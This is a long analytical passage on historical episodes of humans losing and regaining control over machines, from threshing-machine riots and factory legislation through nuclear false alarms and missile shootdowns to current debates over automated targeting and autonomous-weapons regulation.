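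Jedlička faults gradual accounts for leaving out organised opposition. There was plenty of it in this episode, but it changed almost nothing in law except the penalties. The episode supports the persistence hypothesis if the institution in question is the British state, but for the croppers it looks more like gradual loss. A statute of the 1550s had banned gig mills, and the croppers had spent years and a good deal of money asking Parliament to enforce it. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809, so the croppers had lost their legal means of resisting the machines before they began breaking them.

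### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

Farm labourers used to thresh grain by hand in winter, beating it with flails to loosen it from the husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. It spread slowly at first, then faster after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. The machine raised output per worker about fivefold with horse power and tenfold with water power.

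Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher wages and smashed threshing machines. They sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". According to *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, they also expelled overseers of the poor, who handed out relief. Some magistrates sympathised and advised farmers to give up their machines, until the Home Secretary told them that machines deserved the same protection as other property. Soldiers put down the riots. Judges passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

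Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest or were only targets of it. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared their locations with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of those with one. After controlling for population density, occupations, the ratio of men to women and distance from the first riots, they found that each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

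That comparison could still mislead if, for instance, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Clay and non-clay parishes had similar levels of unrest before 1830, but in 1830 the clay parishes had clearly fewer riots, which suggests that the machines caused some of the unrest elsewhere.

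The evidence that threshing machines increased rioting is much stronger than the evidence for how much. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per machine, which is hard to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so this estimate would attribute about 0.4 riots per parish to machines, more than took place. The estimate is probably too high partly because the records are poor. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a machine in the advertisements, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others.

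The same machine led to much less unrest in some places than in others. The association between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave and look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or some sheep. These comparisons rest on simple correlations, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium also mattered. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire when he told the American Economic Association that something will always set off unrest, and that the question is why conditions allowed it to spread.

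Unlike the Luddites, the Swing rioters may have delayed the use of the machines they attacked. Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers did not bring the machines back for years. A 2017 discussion paper by Caprettini and Voth, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. They left that claim out of the published article, so it deserves less confidence than their published findings.

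### Did the riots help pass the Reform Act?

Before 1832 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Many seats belonged to tiny boroughs where a landowner or other patron chose the member, while Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own. The Whigs, who formed a government in November 1830, wanted to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more property owners. Most Tories opposed this. In March 1831 the reform bill survived a vote in the Commons by 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called an election that became a referendum on the bill.

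Most of the Swing riots happened between this election and the previous one. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing. For each of the 244 English constituencies they counted how many of 2,818 riots had occurred within ten kilometres, and compared the count with the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. That share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. They estimated the riots' contribution in three ways:

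| Method | Estimated effect on the Whig share | Part of the 13.7-point rise it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls for earlier results, patronage, occupations and so on | 0.47 points per nearby riot | about two-fifths |
| Comparing similar constituencies with and without riots | about 14 points where more than one riot occurred nearby | about three-quarters |
| Using travel time from the village where the riots began | 2.53 points per nearby riot | all of it |

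Aidt and Franck describe the first result as about half the rise, but on their own figures it is 5.2 points out of 13.7. The third method uses distance from Sevenoaks in Kent to predict riots, because the riots spread from there along roads. That distance may also predict other things that vary across England, and it became a weak predictor of the riots once Aidt and Franck controlled for latitude and longitude. Their checks on the basic finding are more convincing. Nearby riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before the riots peaked, or of the elections of 1826 and 1835. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no significant effect, which fits Aidt and Franck's explanation that voters and patrons reacted to violence they had seen.

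Members of Parliament reacted differently. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the March 1831 vote on the reform bill and found that violence in towns had some influence on members but violence in the countryside had none. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform were important, and some members voted for the bill because their counties would gain seats.

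Even after the election the Lords rejected the bill, Grey resigned, and protests broke out in the industrial towns before the king agreed to create new peers if necessary. The Act became law in June 1832. Aidt and Franck claim to explain only part of this. The Whigs favoured reform before the barn burnings began, and Parliament would surely have reformed itself at some point, though probably not in 1832.

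Together, the two studies provide the best-measured historical case for the abrupt-change hypothesis. Threshing machines helped to cause riots, which frightened voters, who then helped to elect a Parliament that reformed its own elections. But the workers displaced by the machines gained nothing directly from the reform. The Act raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population, and no farm labourer was among the new voters.

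### Why an elite might give away the vote

When Grey introduced the bill, he said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He could have tried a smaller concession, such as raising poor relief for a few years. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why that might have failed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the paper in its background document for Acemoglu and Robinson's Nobel prize in economics, as part of work on how institutions that usually persist sometimes change.

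In the model, a rich elite governs, and a poor majority can revolt only in years when it happens to be organised. In those years the elite can offer the poor money or the vote. The poor know that the money will stop once the threat of revolt has passed. If they get the vote, they set the taxes themselves, and by assumption nobody can take the vote back.

Suppose a country has eight poor people who earn 10 a year each and two rich people who earn 60 each, for a total income of 200. The highest tax anyone will pay without hiding income is 50 per cent, and the state shares the revenue equally. Under a democracy that taxes at this rate, each poor person pays 5, receives 10 and ends up with 15. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the poor to divide the other half, which gives them 12.5 each every year. The poor therefore prefer democracy (15) to revolution (12.5), and revolution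 to their current income (10).

An elite that keeps power will pay only in dangerous years. If the chance of danger in any year is *q*, and people value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, a promise of full redistribution whenever danger arises is worth the same to a poor person as a steady income of

10 + 5 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*)]

With danger in one year out of twenty, the promise is worth about 10.7, which is less than 12.5, so the poor would revolt and the rich would lose everything. Extending the vote leaves each rich person with 40, which is worse than 60 but better than nothing. With danger in three years out of five, the promise is worth 13.2, and the poor will accept it without the vote. The model therefore implies that a well-organised working class may be less likely to get the vote, because its constant pressure makes promises of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson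 suggest that this is why Germany, with the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

The calculation ignores the possibility that the poor may expect to win the vote at the next threat. That expectation makes a payment now worth more to them, because democracy will follow it. In the example, the payment's value rises to about 12, still too little to prevent a revolt. If threats came every ten years, it would be nearly 12.9, enough for the elite to put off reform. The main result of the 2000 paper does not account for this effect, so its prediction is clearest when threats are very rare. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018.

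In this model, unlike in the dependence argument, rulers give way because they fear people, whether or not they need them. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also triggered reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. The model fits the 1832 Reform Act rather badly, however. Acemoglu and Robinson note that, in their model, extending the vote to part of the population creates no binding commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters, and the Act left them far short of a majority. Grey seems to have planned instead to win over the middle classes so that they wouldn't lead the poor. Later extensions fit better, especially that of 1867, which came after riots in Hyde Park and made workers the majority of voters in the towns.

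Some economists doubt that fear was necessary for elites to extend the vote. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that many members of the ruling elite stood to gain from democracy, because politicians who must please a larger electorate spend less on favours and more on things like clean water. This could explain reforms in calm years, but it does not explain why one came in 1832 in particular.

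### Polanyi and the Factory Acts

The first Parliament elected under the new rules made the poor law harsher for labourers. The Act of 1834 tried to end relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people, so that those who could not live on their wages had to move, work for less or enter the workhouse. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that this created a true market in labour in Britain, and that such a market cannot last by itself. It treats labour, land and money as if people produced them for sale. But workers still have to eat when nobody wants to hire them, so leaving everything to prices would destroy the people and places on which the market depends. Polanyi thought that every extension of the market therefore provoked a countermovement, in which people protected themselves by law.

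His theory fits the Factory Acts reasonably well. Acts of 1802 and 1819 limited children's hours in cotton mills but relied on local magistrates, some of whom owned mills, and hardly anyone enforced them. The Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and created four inspectors who could enter mills and bring prosecutions. Four inspectors were too few to watch several thousand mills, but Parliament used their reports to write better laws. In 1844 it required owners to fence dangerous machinery. In 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day, and in 1850 it closed the loophole owners had used to get round this limit.

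Polanyi insisted that nobody had designed the countermovement. Workers' committees, evangelical Tories and landowners who disliked mill owners all pushed for these laws for their own reasons. His critics think he gave protection too much credit. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the Act of 1833 helped large steam-powered mills against their rivals, because water-powered mills had to run long hours whenever the river was high. Clark Nardinelli argued that child labour in the mills was already declining as incomes rose and machines changed. If they are right, the Acts partly wrote into law what some owners wanted and others would soon have accepted anyway. Even so, the inspectors gave the state a way to learn what happened inside a factory and punish the owner for it.

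This supports a demanding version of the persistence hypothesis, in which Parliament and the courts kept their form and gained effective control over something new. They gained it through layering, with new Acts added to earlier ones. The first inspectors came 31 years after the first Act, and many children spent their whole working childhoods in the mills during that time.

Revolt, repression and slow reform also overlapped. Between August 1830 and August 1834, labourers revolted in 45 counties, judges sentenced 252 of them to death, Parliament reformed its elections, and the reformed Parliament then created factory inspectors and cut poor relief. A historian could support any of the three hypotheses by choosing only one of these events.

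### Collisions, lost freight cars and the control revolution

James Beniger, an American sociologist, was interested in a different kind of lost control, in which even the owners could not direct their machines. His book *The Control Revolution* (1986) starts from speed. Until the nineteenth century, goods moved no faster than animals, wind or water could carry them, and a merchant could keep up by writing letters. His model then has four steps:

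1. Steam speeds up transport and production.
2. People can no longer gather and use information fast enough to direct what is moving.
3. Accidents, delays and lost goods follow, which Beniger calls a crisis of control.
4. Organisations restore control by collecting more information and by simplifying what they have to decide, with timetables, standard forms, managers and later the telegraph.

His early example is the Western Railroad, which ran about 150 miles across Massachusetts and into New York. It had a single track, several trains a day in each direction and no telegraph, so a driver could not find out where the oncoming train was. On 5 October 1841 two passenger trains collided head-on, killing a conductor and a passenger and injuring seventeen people. Within two months the company had divided the line into three sections with a manager for each, fixed the places where trains had to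 meet and wait, and forbidden conductors to deviate from the timetable without written orders.

The same problem returned on a larger scale. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, superintendent of the nearly 500-mile Erie Railroad, explained that a manager could personally look after a fifty-mile line but not one ten times as long. He had his subordinates report by telegraph, hourly for trains, and drew up one of the first organisation charts. Railroads also set up offices to track freight cars that ended up on other companies' lines. In Beniger's account, crises followed in factories, where machines produced goods faster than foremen could coordinate the work, and in the 1880s in selling, where firms turned to national advertising to dispose of what they made.

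Beniger's model shows that people can lose effective control of a fast system and regain it by building an organisation. This is evidence against assuming that such losses are permanent, but he mostly studied crises that someone solved. The model also explains little about who regains control. On the Western Railroad, managers regained it, while conductors and drivers lost discretion.

Owners also solved some problems much faster than others. A collision wrecked the Western's trains and frightened off its passengers, so the company acted within weeks. For decades, brakemen lost fingers or died while standing between cars to couple them by hand, but these accidents cost the companies little. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. In the year to June 1889, nearly 2,000 American railroad workers died on the job and about 20,000 were injured. Congress required automatic couplers and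 better brakes in 1893, but the requirement did not take full effect until 1900.

### Bursting boilers

Effective regulation of American steamboats took more than a generation, even though their accidents killed passengers as well as crew. In June 1816 the boiler of the *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River and killed about ten people. The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions over the next 32 years, which killed more than 2,500 people. Engineers disagreed about why boilers burst, so in 1830 the Treasury began paying the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out by experiment. Many congressmen also doubted that the federal government had any right to interfere with private boats.

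Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, 22 years after the *Washington* explosion, when the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed well over a hundred people. The law required inspections and made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but it did not define a safe boiler, and boat owners paid the inspectors for each certificate. Explosions continued. The first effective law came in 1852, 36 years after the *Washington* explosion. It limited pressure, required boilers to pass a water test above their working pressure, and put salaried supervisors over the inspectors. It also required pilots and engineers to have licences, which inspectors could revoke. Deaths fell in the following years.

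The improvement had limits, because the law of 1852 made particular people accountable but could not guarantee that anyone would enforce it. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing over a thousand of the more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boat had a valid certificate, but its boiler had been hastily patched and it was carrying about five times its legal number of passengers. The army convicted one officer of overloading it, then reversed the verdict, and nobody else was held responsible.

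### Who pays for an injured worker?

In 1837 Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver on the Boston and Worcester Railroad, lost a hand when his train ran off the track because a switchman had left a switch in the wrong position. He sued, and in 1842 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the railroad owed him nothing, because he had accepted the risk in return for good wages and the fault was a fellow worker's. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that workers were well placed to watch one another and report carelessness. This reasoning made sense for two men in a workshop, but a driver approaching a switch at speed had no effective control over the man who had set it.

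Courts across the country adopted this rule. The law of negligence kept its outward form, with judges, juries and a right to sue, but accidents for which no employer had to pay became common in industry. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer who investigated 526 deaths at work in and around Pittsburgh in 1906 and 1907, found that more than half of the families of the married men killed had received 100 dollars or less from the employer. For two generations, this was close to what the gradual-loss hypothesis describes. It arose largely because judges applied an old idea about small workshops to railroads and steel mills.

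Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884. Its chancellor hoped to draw workers away from the socialists, a motive consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model. From 1897, Britain required employers in dangerous trades to compensate injured workers without proof of fault. New York passed a compulsory compensation law in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 workers, most of them young women. A lasting law was in force in Wisconsin that year, and by 1920 more than forty states had one. The first American locomotive explosion killed the engine's fireman in 1831, about eighty years before steam railroads and factories came under laws that reliably provided compensation for the injured.

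The fire made reform more urgent, but the economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found that states also acted quickly because many employers had come to prefer a fixed schedule of payments. Legislatures and juries had been making employers liable more often, and lawsuits had become expensive and unpredictable. In return for the payments, workers gave up most of their right to sue. Employers were now much more certain to bear the cost of an accident, but they no longer had to explain how it had happened.

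## Automated warning systems and weapons since 1945

The managers of the Western Railroad had weeks to write new rules after the head-on collision of 1841. Commanders facing nuclear missiles did not have that long, because a government that wrongly believed it was under attack could start a war before anyone found the error. From the 1950s onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union built computer networks to detect an attack, and both left people to decide whether to believe the computers. Those people had formal control, but whether they had effective control depended on how many minutes they had and what else they could check.

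### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A Soviet bomber would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in 10 or less. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents, radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning. About a decade later, satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors increased this to 25–30 minutes.

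War planners then used up much of that warning time by adopting launch-on-warning plans, under which a president fires while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Missiles in silos are easy targets, so a president who waits for the first explosions may have fewer left to fire. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that the American version entered war planning in the late 1970s and weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack before responding.

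The timeline below reconstructs how a land-based missile attack might have unfolded around 1980. The times for briefing the president and launching are rough estimates.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Satellites detect the rocket motors |
| 1 to 3 | Duty officers at four command posts compare their displays, and bomber crews start their engines |
| By about 7 | The warning command judges whether the attack is real |
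| 7 to 10 | Officers reach and brief the president |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| About 15 | Ground radars detect the incoming warheads |
| 17 to 25 | Missile crews receive the order and launch |
| About 30 | Warheads land |

The president would have had three to seven minutes, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later defence secretary. Waiting for radar to confirm what the satellites had detected would have used up most of that time. A missile launched from a submarine would have left even less. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, once took a call from the Pentagon about a reported missile launch off the coast of Oregon. It was a false alarm, but he said it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as the National Security Archive reports in *Colonel Odom's “Chilling”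 Four A.M. Phone Call*.

Odom wanted to change the war plans as well as the computers. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), he compared the plans to those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He proposed forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so the president could choose when to respond. Carter signed a directive on more flexible targeting that summer, but launch on warning remained an option.

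### A test program and a faulty chip

NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, collected American warnings of missile attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a Senate report, describes how the system worked. Satellites detected heat and radars detected solid objects, so a natural event that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. Data from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine missiles also went directly to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. When something looked odd, duty officers held a conference call. They held 1,622 in 1979, more than four a day, and only 78 concerned a possible threat to North America. A second level of call brought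 in senior officers. A third would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a mass attack of 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. A simulated attack had passed from a test computer to the live display, though NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce exactly how. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers had dismissed the attack in less than six minutes, according to the White House papers in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, although he was not aboard. NORAD then banned staff from connecting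 the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and later built a separate test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Several minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed, but NORAD's screens showed no missiles.

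The officers had three reasons for doubt. The sensors had detected no launches, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the alert lasted more than half an hour. A Pentagon officer convened the second level of call partly to end the incident, but the call triggered further precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

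A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. Three days later the fault recurred while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

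NORAD then changed the format of the test message, began checking outgoing messages against the original data and installed a screen to display them. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. The command posts opened permanent voice lines.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the June alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data at every step. But *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, says that the false messages nearly caused an international crisis. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown assured Carter that the safeguards would prevent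 an attack based on false information, but called the situation very serious.

Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. Officers dismissed alarms correctly partly because almost every alarm was false, so their success tends to hide this weakness in the human check. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers would also have recognised a real attack that began with stray data, which cannot be judged from their handling of false alarms.

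### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, a satellite warning centre south of Moscow showed an American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches either, but they could not have done so for several minutes. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm, and engineers later added a cross-check with another satellite.

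Much of this account comes from Petrov himself, and officers above him would also have assessed the warning, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is exaggerated. He had weaker evidence than the Americans did in 1980. They knew that working sensors had detected nothing, while he relied largely on a guess about how the United States would attack.

### Electronic locks and the Soviet Perimeter system

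Both governments wanted weapons that would always work on their leaders' orders and never without those orders. These aims conflict because a safeguard against misuse can also stop someone from using the weapon when ordered to.

The best-known American safeguard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 were alarmed at how lightly American troops guarded the weapons on allied aircraft. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. Some officers objected that a lock might jam or a code might never arrive, and American missile submarines had no such locks throughout the Cold War.

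Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they had a system called Perimeter built. It entered service in the mid-1980s. If the system was switched on, detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. These would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers had considered leaving out the officers but rejected the idea. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

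The lock adds a human step before a weapon can work, whereas Perimeter removes the need for an order from the top. Perimeter's defenders argued that it made war by mistake less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the attack was real. This is a good argument against launch on warning, but it depends on the officers in the bunker, who would have had formal control over whether to fire but no superiors to ask and little information beyond the system's own readings.

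### Are such accidents built in?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would have serious accidents however well people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he attributed such accidents to the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. At NORAD, for example, the test messages used to check the lines produced the false attack warning.

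A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that seemed to escape this problem, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents were rarer than the dangers would suggest. The group found leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation.

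Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear command. He found a long series of near-accidents, although the military's money, discipline and strong motive to avoid mistakes should have made this an easy case for the Berkeley group. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which sent nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway. An officer stopped them by driving out and flashing his lights.

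Sagan also found safeguards that created new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its warning radar in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, it would have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm. Sagan argued that officials learned too little from such events because they blamed a cheap part or a careless person and did not change the design.

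He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations stay safe most of the time, and had never claimed they could rule out accidents. The near-accidents can support both views, since in each one something failed and then something else worked. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't settle the matter either. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent a year since 1960, when a radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for missiles, the world would have had slightly better than even odds of avoiding one for the next 66 years.

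### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Crews defending against aircraft and missiles have less time to decide than those handling nuclear warnings. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly, recording that it was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But men in the control room told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code. He fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

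Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left late. The ship radioed warnings and received no answer. The captain of a nearby American frigate judged the aircraft was no threat, so a correct decision was possible in the time available.

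The Navy's investigation found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told. It recommended a mild letter of censure for one of his officers, but the defence secretary declined to approve it, so no one was disciplined. Rogers later received a medal for his period in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery's radar. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic challenge, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its identification equipment had failed. They could not easily check with anyone else because their communications equipment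 was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American Navy jet and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer ordered launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so its missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. A Pentagon advisory board concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that Patriots had faced nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If each of those flights had passed a Patriot once, and the system had mistaken one in ten thousand for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. No one was publicly punished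 for either shootdown, though organisations in other fields have often blamed the nearest operator.

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, so more human judgement would not have saved the airliner. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had too little independent information to overrule a system that was wrong. In both cases a person had authority over the weapon but did not correctly identify the target in the minutes available.

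### Automated targeting and human approval

A US Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The word "appropriate" gives the department some sensible flexibility, since nobody could approve each shot at a swarm of missiles, but it also makes violations hard to prove.

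Much of the automation in recent wars has been in choosing targets. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon pilot for recognising objects in images, and by 2024 it was supporting Ukraine's operations against Russia (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Myth, Power, and Agency*, argues that such systems spread responsibility between people and software in unforeseen ways, even when a person makes the final decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that in 2026 AI helped the United States strike an unprecedented number of Iranian targets in a short time, and reports of civilian casualties.

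The most detailed claims about human approval of automated targeting concern Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval in those cases was mostly a formality.

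There has been little sign of a public backlash that would force governments to stop using military AI. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and found that support for military AI fell as systems became more autonomous or more lethal. Weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country, but people did not reject military AI as a whole. Surprisingly, people who saw more risks in AI were somewhat more likely to support its military uses, perhaps because they thought their own country would need military AI too.

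Governments have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US nuclear review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions about using them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter. But the joint statement does not cover the information leaders use to decide. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines because of a number on a screen, even though people controlled every decision.

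### This year's review conference

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human approval. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under a 1980 convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate conventional arms. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, an expert group agreed on elements of possible rules but left open whether they would be binding.

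The Geneva conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and a month before the agreement, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Decisions need the consent of all 128 parties. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

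Some observers and former officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines did this and obtained a ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use while leaving some of the main producers free to build them. Existing law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. It is less specific about how much time or information the person responsible must have.

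### Do armies still control their machines?

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that AI systems' predictions from past data are useful only if the data are good and people have agreed on what they want. Firms can often meet both conditions because they work within stable rules and repeat the same tasks. In war, enemies hide and deceive, conditions change, and allies disagree about aims. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in routine areas such as logistics and personnel. He also expects armies that use it to need more people to supply data, repair software and decide what to do with the results. If he is right, soldiers and technicians might keep some of their political leverage.

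David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel on President Reagan's planned missile defences. He pointed out that military software becomes reliable only after people have used and fixed it in the field. Missile defence software would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against weapons whose features the enemy could change that day.

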